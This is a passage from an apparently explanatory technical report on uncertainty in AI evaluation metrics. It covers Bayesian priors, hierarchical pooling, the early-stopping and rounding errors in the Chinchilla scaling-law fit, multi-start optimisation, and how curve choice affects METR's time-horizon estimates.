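For a fitted metric, the prior covers all the model's parameters, so the evaluator has to state how probable different curves were before the test. Most models have no formula for the posterior, so software draws thousands of parameter values from it, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of parameter values in proportion to its posterior probability. The evaluator calculates the horizon for every draw and takes percentiles, as with the bootstrap, except that the data stay fixed and the parameters vary.

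The walk can get stuck, so evaluators run several chains and compare them. A common check, R-hat, compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain, and it should be close to 1. Bowyer and colleagues' model for paired comparisons uses a different sampling method, which draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights them by their likelihood. Arawjo reports that this method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, probably because few of the candidates still fit the data well.

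One possible prior for the 40 tasks gives equal probability to every pair of success rates at one and four hours in which the rate doesn't rise with task length. With this prior, the 95% credible interval for the horizon runs from 2.2 to roughly 3,600 hours, and the probability that the horizon exceeds 16 hours is 14%. The interval has an upper end only because the prior gives zero probability to an exactly flat curve.

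If the evaluator is instead certain, based on earlier AIs, that the steepness is 0.59, the interval shrinks to about 2.3 to 12 hours, and the probability of a horizon above 16 hours falls to 0.5%. The AI passed the same 27 tasks in both cases. The data provide little information about the steepness, so the prior largely determines the upper limit.

### Partial pooling

An evaluator can estimate how much steepness varies between AIs by fitting the data from all of them together, rather than assuming a steepness. A hierarchical model does this by treating the values for different AIs, tasks or categories as draws from a common distribution, which it also estimates. This produces partial pooling, in which each estimate moves towards the common average, and moves further when its own data are sparse.

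A chatbot's harmful-answer rate might average 10% across many categories of request, and the spread between categories might give the common distribution the same weight as 20 answers, two of them harmful. A category with two harmful answers in five would then get an estimate of (2 + 2)/(5 + 20), or 16%, instead of 40%. A category with 80 harmful answers in 200 also has a raw rate of 40%, but its estimate would be 82/220, or 37%.

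Pooling reduces the average error when the categories are alike. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) used pooling to compare pairs of classifiers across many data sets. Their estimation error was lower than that from averaging within each data set. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray automatically grouped similar prompts in tests of resistance to attacks, and their hierarchical model reduced the average error by 4% to 73%.

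The same adjustment makes an unusually dangerous category look safer than it is. In the example, the 95% credible interval for the category with two harmful answers in five is about 5% to 32%, which excludes the observed rate of 40%. The Wilson interval for the same five answers is 12% to 77%.

### HiBayES and NIST's statistical models

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a hierarchical Bayesian framework and software package for evaluations, published by the UK AI Security Institute. It models the log-odds of success, with nested effects for AIs, domains, benchmarks or tasks. By default, the software runs four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up draws, and keeps 2,000 to 4,000 further draws per chain.

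In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its score at 47% on coding (95% credible interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). The plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate is midway between the two domain scores, because it averages over domains instead of questions. The two averages are different estimands, and the evaluator has to choose between them.

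Luettgau and colleagues warn that conventional error bars are too narrow, but their graphs compare 95% credible intervals with bars of one standard error. A conventional 95% interval for coding runs from 44% to 50%, almost the same as their credible interval. With this many questions, the hierarchical model hardly changed the interval for either domain.

The choice of statistical model matters more in Luettgau and colleagues' third example, which used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. Four AIs made 11,650 attempts, about ten per task at each setting. On most tasks, the AIs either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fits this pattern badly, so they used a beta-binomial model, which gives every task its own success rate and had better estimated accuracy on new data. They also recommend hierarchical models for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, since a single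 agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

Their rule for comparing AIs is less convincing. They call two AIs equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. An AI tested on five tasks has such a wide interval that it could be called equivalent to almost any other. Calculating the difference between the AIs in every posterior draw is better. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the share of draws in which one AI is ahead is the probability that it is better. Corani and colleagues also calculate the probability that the difference is too small to matter.

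In the February 2026 NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. They fitted generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a capability for each AI and a difficulty for each question. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy on the wider population of questions. According to NIST's summary, the simple average with one standard formula had the widest intervals, averaging repeated trials gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions about how difficulty varies.

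The mixed model also separates sources of variation that an average hides. The AIs scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their performance varied more from question to question. Adding questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the table task, while adding attempts per question would reduce it more on the logic task.

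### Four intervals compared

| Method | Main assumption | Cost | Typical failure | Horizon from 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | The log-likelihood is nearly a parabola | One fit and its Hessian | Gives an upper limit when the data set none | 1.5 to 17 hours |
| Profile | The likelihood is correct and there are enough data for the 1.92 cut-off | One refit per candidate value | Wrong width when outcomes are dependent or weighted | 2.3 hours to infinity |
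| Bootstrap | The resampled units are independent and represent the population | Thousands of refits | Too narrow with few units; dropped refits hide a missing limit | 2.3 hours to infinity |
| Bayesian | The prior and the model are both reasonable | Thousands of draws and convergence checks | The prior decides what the data leave open | 2.2 to 3,600 hours with the weak prior |

All four assume the logistic curve is correct. The bootstrap is usually the easiest choice when outcomes fall into many clusters. With few clusters, a hierarchical Bayesian model may do better if the evaluator can justify its prior.

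### Priors in safety reports

The strongest reason to use a prior is that safety decisions need a probability. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a developer that becomes concerned when an AI answers 25% of a benchmark correctly. A score of 24.9% is hardly safer than 25.1%, but only the higher score crosses the threshold. A posterior gives the probability that the true rate is above 25%, and the developer can decide in advance what probability is too high.

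A prior also lets evaluators use what they already know. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for scores in which the prior can include evidence from earlier tests when justified. Luettgau and colleagues add that writing down a prior lets others criticize it, and that treating every performance level as equally likely is itself an assumption, often an implausible one.

Bowyer and colleagues are more cautious and prefer flat priors. An informative prior gives narrower intervals, but it improves them only if the information is right, and evaluators rarely have reliable information of this kind. In the paper's tests on simulated AIs that mostly did well or mostly did badly, flat priors still generally gave coverage at least as good as the normal approximation did.

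When incidents are rare, even weak priors can give different bounds. After 100 answers with none harmful, a flat prior gives a 95% upper bound of 2.9% on the rate of harmful answers. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for an evaluator with no prior information, gives 1.9%.

The most tempting source for a prior is tests of an AI's earlier versions, but such a prior can hide the kind of change that safety tests are meant to detect. Suppose earlier versions gave two harmful answers in 1,000, and the new version gives five in 50. A prior that counts all the earlier answers in full leads to an estimate of 7/1,050, or 0.7%, although the new version's observed rate is 10%. Giving the earlier results the weight of only 50 answers raises the estimate to 5.1%. A developer that wants to release the new version has an incentive to choose the stronger prior.

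An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing the prior before the test and also publishing the result under a weak prior. For the 40 tasks, readers would then see both the 0.5% and the 14% probability of a horizon above 16 hours.

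## Starting points, early stopping and multiple optima

Local, profile and bootstrap intervals all depend on the fitting software finding the best fit, which it sometimes fails to do. The software starts from a guess, moves uphill on the log-likelihood and stops when the slope is close to zero, so it can end up on the wrong peak or stop before it reaches any peak. The logistic curve for the 40 tasks has only one peak, so only early stopping could spoil that fit. Scaling laws and models with hidden groups can have both problems.

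### Two peaks from two observations

A local optimum is a set of parameter values that fits better than all nearby values, though a better fit may exist elsewhere. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead the search to it.

Two observations are enough to produce two peaks. Suppose they are −3 and 3, and the evaluator assumes a Cauchy distribution with a spread of 1. This is a bell-like curve with such heavy tails that values far from the centre are common. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of the centre *θ* is

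ℓ(*θ*) = −ln(1 + (*θ* − 3)²) − ln(1 + (*θ* + 3)²)

When the distribution has heavy tails, placing the centre near one observation and treating the other as an outlier gives a better fit than placing it halfway between them. The log-likelihood therefore has two equal peaks, at about −2.8 and 2.8, and a valley at zero that is only 1.02 units lower. A search that climbs in small steps ends at 2.8 if it starts above zero and at −2.8 if it starts below.

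At the right-hand peak the standard error is 0.75, so the local interval runs from 1.4 to 4.3 and excludes the other peak at −2.8, which fits equally well. The region within 1.92 log-likelihood units of the peaks runs from −4.7 to 4.7 and includes both, although two observations are too few for Wilks's theorem to guarantee 95% coverage. If the observations were −6 and 6, the log-likelihood would drop by 2.25 units between the peaks, and the region would split into two intervals, from −8.0 to −2.5 and from 2.5 to 8.0.

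No check at this peak can reveal the other peak, because at 2.8 the slope is zero and the log-likelihood curves downwards, as it should at any peak. A search that starts at exactly zero, a common default, stops immediately at a local minimum because the slope is zero there too. Only the upward curve at that point shows that it is not a peak.

In *Estimation of Random-Coefficient Demand Models*, Knittel and Metaxoglou (2014) fitted a standard economic model to two well-known data sets. Their optimisers often stopped at points that failed the tests on slope and curvature, and sometimes at local optima. *The Plateau Problem in the Heteroskedastic Probit Model* (2015) describes a plateau far from the maximum, where the log-likelihood may be too flat for a search to move off it. According to *Revisiting Inference for ARMA Models* (2023), even the accepted way of fitting a very common time-series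 model frequently gives suboptimal estimates, and most users don't know this.

### The Chinchilla interval

The best-known case in AI concerns a scaling law. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a larger model and more training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models at DeepMind to find the best division. One of their three methods was to fit the formula

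*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, *N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so for a fixed budget *C*, a larger *N* means a smaller *D*. The loss is lowest where α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β, which makes the best model size grow in proportion to *C*^*a*, with

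*a* = β/(α + β)

If *a* is 0.5, model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The other two methods supported this, and DeepMind used the results to train a model called Chinchilla. The fitted formula gave a lower exponent, with a very narrow interval of 0.454 to 0.455. The published interval for the data exponent, 1 − *a*, was 0.542 to 0.543. This was odd, because the two exponents must add up to one, and no values from these intervals do.

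Hoffmann and colleagues measured the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small gaps and linear for large ones, so a few odd training runs can't dominate the fit. They minimised it with L-BFGS, a version of BFGS that needs less memory. To guard against local optima, they started from every point on a grid with five values each for α, β and ln *E* and six each for ln *A* and ln *B*, 4,500 starts in all, and kept the best result.

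In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI tried to replicate the fit. They reconstructed part of the data from a published graph, in which each dot's position showed the model's size and compute, and its colour showed the loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five outliers, refitted the formula to the other 240 training runs, and estimated the uncertainty from 4,000 bootstrap resamples.

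| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| *a* | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Width of the 80% interval for *a* | 0.001 | about 0.05 |
| Implied best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The refit's standard error for *a* was 0.018, which makes its interval roughly 50 times as wide as the original one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 50 times narrower would take 50², or 2,500, times as many training runs, which means 600,000 instead of 240. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had between 400 and 500 runs.

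### How averaging the loss stopped the search

After the first version of the replication appeared, Borgeaud explained that the interval was narrow because the software had minimised the average Huber loss over the training runs instead of the sum. Both have their minimum in the same place, but the average has a slope hundreds of times smaller. The search stops when its progress is small enough, so using the average can make the search stop before it reaches the minimum.

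The Huber loss made this worse because, at the setting used, no single run can contribute a slope of more than 0.001 per unit of log loss. Suppose a search stops once the overall slope is below 0.00001, a common default. If the software adds up the contributions of 400 runs, they have to cancel almost perfectly before the search stops, but if it averages them, they only have to cancel to within about 1% of the largest possible contribution.

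The grid of 4,500 starting points did not prevent the searches from stopping too early, because they all used the same stopping rule. A grid helps to find the right basin, but a search in that basin can still stop before it reaches the optimum.

The bootstrap refits also stopped early. Their parameters hardly moved from the starting values, so the refits gave very similar estimates and the interval was very narrow. The interval's width reflected how far the optimiser moved before stopping much more than how much *a* would vary across samples. In the 40-task example, refits that started at 5.06 hours and never moved would give an interval of 5.1 to 5.1 hours, although the correct bootstrap interval has no upper limit.

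Four checks would catch most failures of this kind:

- Record the slope at the end of every refit, on the scale of the summed loss. The software's own success message isn't enough, since a search that stops early may still report success.
- Repeat some refits from starting points well away from the original estimate. On the same resample, both searches should end in the same place.
- Compare the bootstrap standard error with the local one. They needn't match in a small sample, but a 50-fold difference almost certainly means that something has failed.
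- Restart failed refits from new points instead of dropping them.

Besiroglu and colleagues used only one start per resample. They had switched from L-BFGS to BFGS and found that BFGS came very close to the minimum without a grid of starting points.

Averaging the loss is harmless if the evaluator tightens the stopping rule to match, but risky otherwise. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how scaling-law fits can go wrong, averages the Chinchilla objective and minimises it with SciPy's default L-BFGS-B settings, which it describes as common practice. Anyone who copies this setup should repeat the fit with the summed loss and check whether the parameters change.

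### Rounding, and what depended on the fit

Rounding did even more damage to the published formula than early stopping. The paper gave β as 0.28, while a comment in its source files had 0.2849. For a typical data set of 10¹¹ tokens, that small change makes the term *B*/*D*^β about 13% too large. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the Huber loss into a log-likelihood to compare the versions on their 240 runs:

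| Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 562 |
| Original, unrounded | 838 |
| Refit | 880 |

Rounding therefore accounted for about 276 units and early stopping for another 42. Once the rounding was corrected, the two fits looked almost the same on a graph of the errors, but the remaining difference of 42 units was still far above the 1.92 cut-off for a 95% interval. That difference also mattered in practice. The original fit implied using about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20, so a reader could have concluded that the formula itself was wrong.

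Other researchers had already built on the faulty numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of how to trade compute used in training against compute used in running a model, a widely read argument that AI developers might run out of text, and some of Epoch AI's own work. Epoch had estimated an upper bound on the compute needed to train AI systems that can replace human researchers. This forecast is relevant to safety.

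Independent experiments support the corrected exponent. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) analysed over 900 training runs and estimated *a* at 0.497, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.50. Their first attempt, which imitated the setup of an older study, had given 0.835, with an interval of 0.82 to 0.85. They got the lower estimate after counting the compute of the models' last layer, shortening a warm-up phase that was too long for small models, and tuning the training settings for each size. Both intervals are narrow because the points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, and neither accounts for mistakes in how the models were trained.

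### Flat directions in the scaling law

Many researchers blame the difficulty of these fits on local optima, but Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) put more of the blame on flat directions. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, they consider the worry about local optima either unfounded or easy to address. They quote the view of a 2025 survey, *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, that sensitivity to starting values comes partly from "the presence of many local minima". The survey also warns that the optimisation method can affect a study's conclusions, and Czech and colleagues report that over half of the more than 50 papers it covers don't fully specify how they fitted their law.

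They calculated the Hessian for a simulated scaling law with no noise. Its eigenvalues ranged from about 8 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁶, so the curvature was hundreds of billions of times greater in the steepest direction than in the flattest. The steep directions are mostly changes in the exponents α and β, and the two flattest are changes in the coefficients *A* and *B*. A search makes rapid progress on the exponents, but then the total loss stops falling noticeably, so the software stops before it has settled the coefficients.

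Near the optimum, the slope of the loss equals the curvature times the remaining distance. In this case, a search that stops at a slope of 0.00001 can end 1.25 units short in the flattest direction, which hardly matters for a coefficient in the hundreds. Averaging the loss over the 75 simulated runs divides the curvature by 75, which increases that distance to about 94 units.

Czech and colleagues avoid the flat directions with a method called variable projection. If α and β are fixed, the formula becomes

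*L* = *E* + *A* × (a known number) + *B* × (another known number)

With α and β fixed, this is an ordinary linear regression, so the software can calculate the best *E*, *A* and *B* exactly. The search only has to cover α and β (a two-parameter profile). In the simulated example, this reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues from 3.5 × 10¹¹ to about 11. It also allows a much finer grid, since 1,024 points give 32 values per parameter when searching two parameters but only four when searching all five.

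In a test with noisy simulated data, they ran each method 9,216 times and recorded its largest error in *a*:

| Method | Largest error in *a* |
|---|---|
| Five parameters, one random start | 296% |
| Five parameters, grid of starts | 74% |
| Five parameters, grid of starts, logarithms as in the original Chinchilla fit | 44% |
| Variable projection | 34% |

The largest error is a sensible measure here because a developer usually fits a scaling law once and can't average over thousands of attempts. Variable projection and the fits with a grid had similar typical errors.

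These results don't rule out local optima in the five-parameter problem. The failures from a single random start could come from local optima, flat directions or both. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can find the best fit to any chosen precision by searching a fine grid over the full range of α and β, because both usually lie between 0 and 1.

Variable projection works only for squared errors in the loss itself. With the logarithms and Huber loss of the original method, *E*, *A* and *B* no longer enter linearly. The choice of objective also affects the estimate, even when the optimiser works perfectly. On 217 Chinchilla runs, variable projection gives an *a* of 0.567, and a five-parameter fit to the same objective agrees. Using logarithms lowers it to 0.557. Besiroglu and colleagues used the Huber loss and a slightly different selection of runs, and their estimate of 0.513 is about three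 of their standard errors below 0.567.

Many developers avoid the difficult fit by using another of the Chinchilla methods, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget and needs no search. Czech and colleagues show that this method is biased even without noise, unless α and β are equal and the model sizes are well centred. For Meta's Llama 3, they estimate that it overstated the best number of training tokens by about 60%, which would waste 6.5% of the training compute.

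### Using profiles to find better optima

Hess and colleagues turned the profile likelihood into a tool for escaping local optima. Their algorithm deliberately looks for refits that beat the supposed maximum:

1. Profile each parameter at 51 evenly spaced values, from four standard errors below the estimate to four above, starting every refit from the current estimates.
2. Collect every refit that has a higher log-likelihood than the current best.
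3. Release the fixed parameter in each of these, continue the search and remove duplicates.
4. Repeat the whole procedure from the new solutions until nothing improves.

They tried it on a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train journeys. One model had nine parameters and assumed two hidden classes of traveller with different priorities. The first fit passed the usual checks on its Hessian, and the researchers say an analyst would have been justified in accepting it. But 99 of the 450 refits improved on it, leading to four distinct solutions with log-likelihoods 13.7 to 25.7 units higher. Further rounds from all four ended at the same best solution.

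The better fit changed the estimates a railway planner would use. The average amount travellers would pay for more frequent trains rose by 31%, and its variation between people rose by 94%. The value of a shorter journey fell by 10%. Most of the new values were still inside the old 95% intervals, so the old intervals were less misleading than the old estimates. In the new solution, one class was far more sensitive to price than any reasonable starting guess would have suggested, and several inferior optima lay between such guesses and that solution.

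Hess and colleagues' other model let preferences vary continuously between travellers. Of 700 refits, 210 beat the first solution, reaching 76 distinct new solutions, but the best improved the log-likelihood by only 1.77 units. The average value of more frequent trains fell by 9%, and the other two average values hardly changed. Some of the 76 may be artefacts, because this model's log-likelihood has no exact formula and the software approximated it with 500 simulated draws. They note that changing the number of draws can change the solution.

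The algorithm searches around the current solution, so it can still miss an optimum further away. It also takes a lot of computation, with 50 refits per parameter in every round. Unlike random starts, its refits can also be used to check whether the log-likelihood is close enough to a parabola for local intervals. In both models, the log-likelihood was closer to a parabola around the final solution than around the first.

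### How many starting points

Multi-start is simpler. The evaluator runs the fit from many starting points and keeps the best result. If each random start has a 5% chance of landing in the best basin, the chance that all *n* starts miss it is 0.95*ⁿ*:

| Starts | Chance of missing the best basin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

The evaluator doesn't know the 5% in advance, but the rule of three still gives a bound. If 100 random starts find nothing better than the current solution, probably less than 3% of starts would lead to a better optimum. This bound applies only to the region from which the evaluator drew the starts. If the best basin lies outside that region, as it probably would have in the Swiss survey, more starts from the same region won't find it.

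It therefore helps to record how often each solution turned up. If 40 of 100 starts reached the best solution, that is fairly reassuring, but if only one did, there may well be other solutions that no start reached. An estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next start finds a new optimum at roughly the number of optima found exactly once, divided by the number of starts. With eight such optima in 100 starts, the chance is about 8%. The evaluator should run every search to convergence before counting, or one optimum will look like several.

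A wide search followed by careful local searches often works better than local searches alone. *Global Parameter Identification and Uncertainty Quantification of reduced-order ADM1* (2026) compared ways of choosing starting points for fitting a biogas model. Two evolutionary algorithms, which keep and recombine the best candidates, found much better fits than scattered random samples did. Later local searches ended at different optima, and the best came from refining the result of one of the evolutionary algorithms. *Fast and effortless computation of profile likelihoods using CONNECT* (2023), from cosmology, combines BFGS with basin-hopping, which jumps from one optimum to a new starting point and searches again. This method often needed only a few local searches because the paper's approximation to the likelihood is smooth.

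Scaling-law studies still use grids of starting points similar to the original Chinchilla grid. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fitted the five-parameter formula to 22 training runs from 4,500 starts, then compared the formula's predictions with the losses of four held-out runs. This extra check is useful because a fit that stopped far from the optimum would probably predict new runs badly. However, the check can't distinguish between two optima that make similar predictions for those runs but different predictions for much larger models.

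### Equivalent and rival optima

Some optima differ only in how the hidden types are labeled. Suppose an evaluator models dangerous requests as a mixture of two hidden types, one that draws harmful answers 2% of the time and another 30% of the time. Calling the riskier type "type 1" or "type 2" makes no difference to the fit. With *K* types there are *K*! equivalent optima, so five types have 120. They all give the same overall rate of harmful answers, so finding several of them is no cause for concern.

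Relabelling causes trouble when the evaluator combines fits. If the riskier type is type 1 in half of the bootstrap refits and type 2 in the rest, the interval for type 1 will stretch from around 2% to around 30%, and the average of about 16% will describe neither type. Evaluators usually fix this by sorting the types by rate in every refit before calculating anything. Sorting works less well when the types have similar rates, because they can swap places by chance.

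Rival optima give different values for the metric itself. Suppose an evaluator fits a more complicated curve to a set of tasks and finds two:

| | Log-likelihood | 50% time horizon | Local 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum A | −100.0 | 5 hours | 3 to 8 hours |
| Optimum B | −100.8 | 20 hours | 12 to 33 hours |

The outcomes are only about 2.2 times as probable under A as under B. If the evaluator reports A alone, the horizon appears safely below the developer's 16-hour limit, but the data give little reason to rule out B. Hess and colleagues explain that, under suitable conditions, one of the local optima is guaranteed to approach the truth as data accumulate, but statistical theory doesn't identify which one. Analysts normally choose the highest optimum, and when two are this close, they may easily pick the wrong one.

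A report should therefore give both optima, with their log-likelihoods and horizons. A profile interval covers both if the refits search every basin, because it includes all horizons whose profile log-likelihood is within 1.92 units of the highest peak. Optimum B is 0.8 units below that peak, so its part of the interval, roughly 14 to 29 hours, is narrower than its local interval. The full interval is then about 3 to 8 hours and 14 to 29 hours, unless the horizons in between also fall within the cut-off. The 1.92 cut-off assumes a single peak, so the interval's coverage is uncertain here. The evaluator can check the coverage by simulating data from each optimum and repeating the whole analysis, including the multi-start.

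A Bayesian analysis can weigh the two peaks. With a flat prior, a peak's share of the posterior depends on its height times its width. If B's peak were four times as wide as A's, B would hold about 64% of the probability despite its worse fit. The sampling software also has to draw from both peaks. Chains that all start near A may never reach B, and R-hat would still be close to 1 because the chains match each other. Starting the chains from the different optima found by multi-start makes the disagreement visible. But if the chains rarely cross between the peaks, the number of draws at each one reflects where the chains started, so it can't be used to estimate that peak's probability.

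## The time horizon: intervals when the curve itself is in doubt

Even a perfect optimiser finds only the best curve of the kind the evaluator chose, and all four kinds of interval are calculated as if that choice were correct. METR's time horizon is a good test of how much the choice matters, because METR publishes its results task by task and others have refitted them with different curves.

### METR's model

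METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human and fits each AI's curve separately. If *t* is the human time, the chance that the AI succeeds is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

This is the logistic curve from the 40-task example, rewritten so that the 50% time horizon, *h*, is a parameter. *β* is the curve's steepness per unit of the natural logarithm of time. With METR's family weights, a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

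Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

*h*₈₀ = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

In the 40-task example, *h* is 5.06 hours and *β* is 0.593/ln 2, or 0.86, so the 80% horizon is one hour, as before. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not separate measurements. In a note on the metric's limitations, METR (2026) warned that doing better on tasks an AI usually fails can lower its 80% horizon, because those successes make the curve shallower.

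METR's hierarchical bootstrap covers only sampling uncertainty. Every refit uses a logistic curve, so the intervals leave out model uncertainty. They also leave out errors in the human times, because every resample copies those errors unchanged.

### Near the end of the task suite

METR's intervals used to extend by about a factor of two in each direction. They widened when AIs began to pass the longest tasks:

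| AI | Task suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 56 minutes | 28 to 94 minutes | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains the last row in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs tasks that an AI can solve and harder ones that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and no task there takes more than 30 hours, so there were few failures to set an upper limit. David Rein of METR wrote of the result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

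The third row shows the effect of Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite that METR introduced early in 2026. It has 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. METR has human completion times for only five of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest.

The new suite also changed the horizon estimates. GPT-5's rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new estimates were inside the old intervals, but this is only weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough. The intervals describe how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, in which case the estimand changed as well.

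Within months this suite was also too short. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A developer that had promised extra safeguards at 16 hours could not have relied on this suite to determine when its model had passed that limit.

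METR's next update, in November 2026, extended the suite and added a capability index (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the added tasks should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. AIs did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A horizon fitted to tasks with checkable answers doesn't cover this kind of work, even if its interval is narrow.

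Having too few long tasks can distort the estimate as well as the interval. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a different set of tasks to measure what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The fitted horizon was 150 minutes, but the set had few long tasks. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with lengths from 2 to 96 hours and made the plausible assumption that the model would fail them all, the horizon fell to about 19 minutes, roughly an eighth of the original estimate.

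### How failures on easy tasks raise the horizon

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AIs occasionally fail them. Suppose the evaluator adds 50 one-minute tasks to the 40 tasks in the running example and refits the curve without weights:

| One-minute tasks passed | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 5.1 hours | 1.0 hours |
| 50 of 50 | 4.5 hours | 1.2 hours |
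| 47 of 50 | 9.6 hours | 0.45 hours |

Failing three of the easiest tasks more than doubles the 50% horizon, although the AI has done strictly worse. A curve steep enough to fit the long tasks well gives a failure at one minute a probability below 1%, so three failures in 50 greatly reduce its log-likelihood. The best fit is therefore a flatter curve, which predicts failure about 5% of the time at one minute. This curve still has to pass near the observed rates at one and four hours. Beyond four hours it falls more slowly and reaches 50% at a longer task length, because the example has no tasks over four hours to pull it down.

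METR showed the same effect on real results in its March 2026 analysis of modelling choices. When it counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The change substantially lowered the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because that AI's horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

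Until March 2026, METR fitted its curves with a penalty that made them too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong AIs and tended to lower those of weak ones. Most tasks are shorter than a strong AI's horizon, so the data determine the upper part of its curve, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a weak AI, the data mostly determine the lower part, and a shallower curve rises more slowly as tasks get shorter, so it reaches 50% at a shorter length. The current code keeps the penalty but makes it negligible by giving the log-likelihood 10,000 times as much weight as before. The published intervals did not reveal the error because the bootstrap repeated it in every refit.

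### Other curves through the same results

METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the curve. One gives every AI's curve the same steepness. Another multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a 0.5% chance of failure. A third does the same and adds correlation between repeated attempts. Others use differently shaped curves, including a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0 and 100% much more slowly. Some minimise squared errors, which limits the influence of a surprising failure. The most flexible methods, such as local regression and a rolling average, assume no particular formula.

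For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other AIs were generally less sensitive to the choice of method. Most alternative methods lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

METR compared the methods by leave-one-family-out validation. For each AI, it fitted the curve to all but one family of tasks, predicted the results on the omitted family, and repeated this for every family. It omitted whole families because similar tasks in the fitting data would have made the results too easy to predict. Using the same steepness for every AI gave the best predictions, both by squared error and by log-likelihood. METR had first tried pulling each AI's steepness towards the average, and predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. Each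 AI's steepness is apparently so poorly measured that ignoring the differences gives better predictions than estimating them.

With a common steepness, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every AI, so publishing both doesn't help to compare AIs. METR's figures imply that this version puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours instead of 12. Several other methods, including the ordinary logistic curve, predicted almost as well, so the test doesn't establish which method is best. It also can't show which curve is right above 30 hours, because there are no tasks of that length to leave out.

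The choice of curve affects the ranking of AIs less than it affects their time horizons. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method, which fits a logistic curve, to mathematical programming problems and compared the result with a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two curves gave nearly the same ranking and horizons of similar magnitude. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient formula that doesn't describe how an AI's reasoning breaks down.

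### Public tasks and uncertain human times

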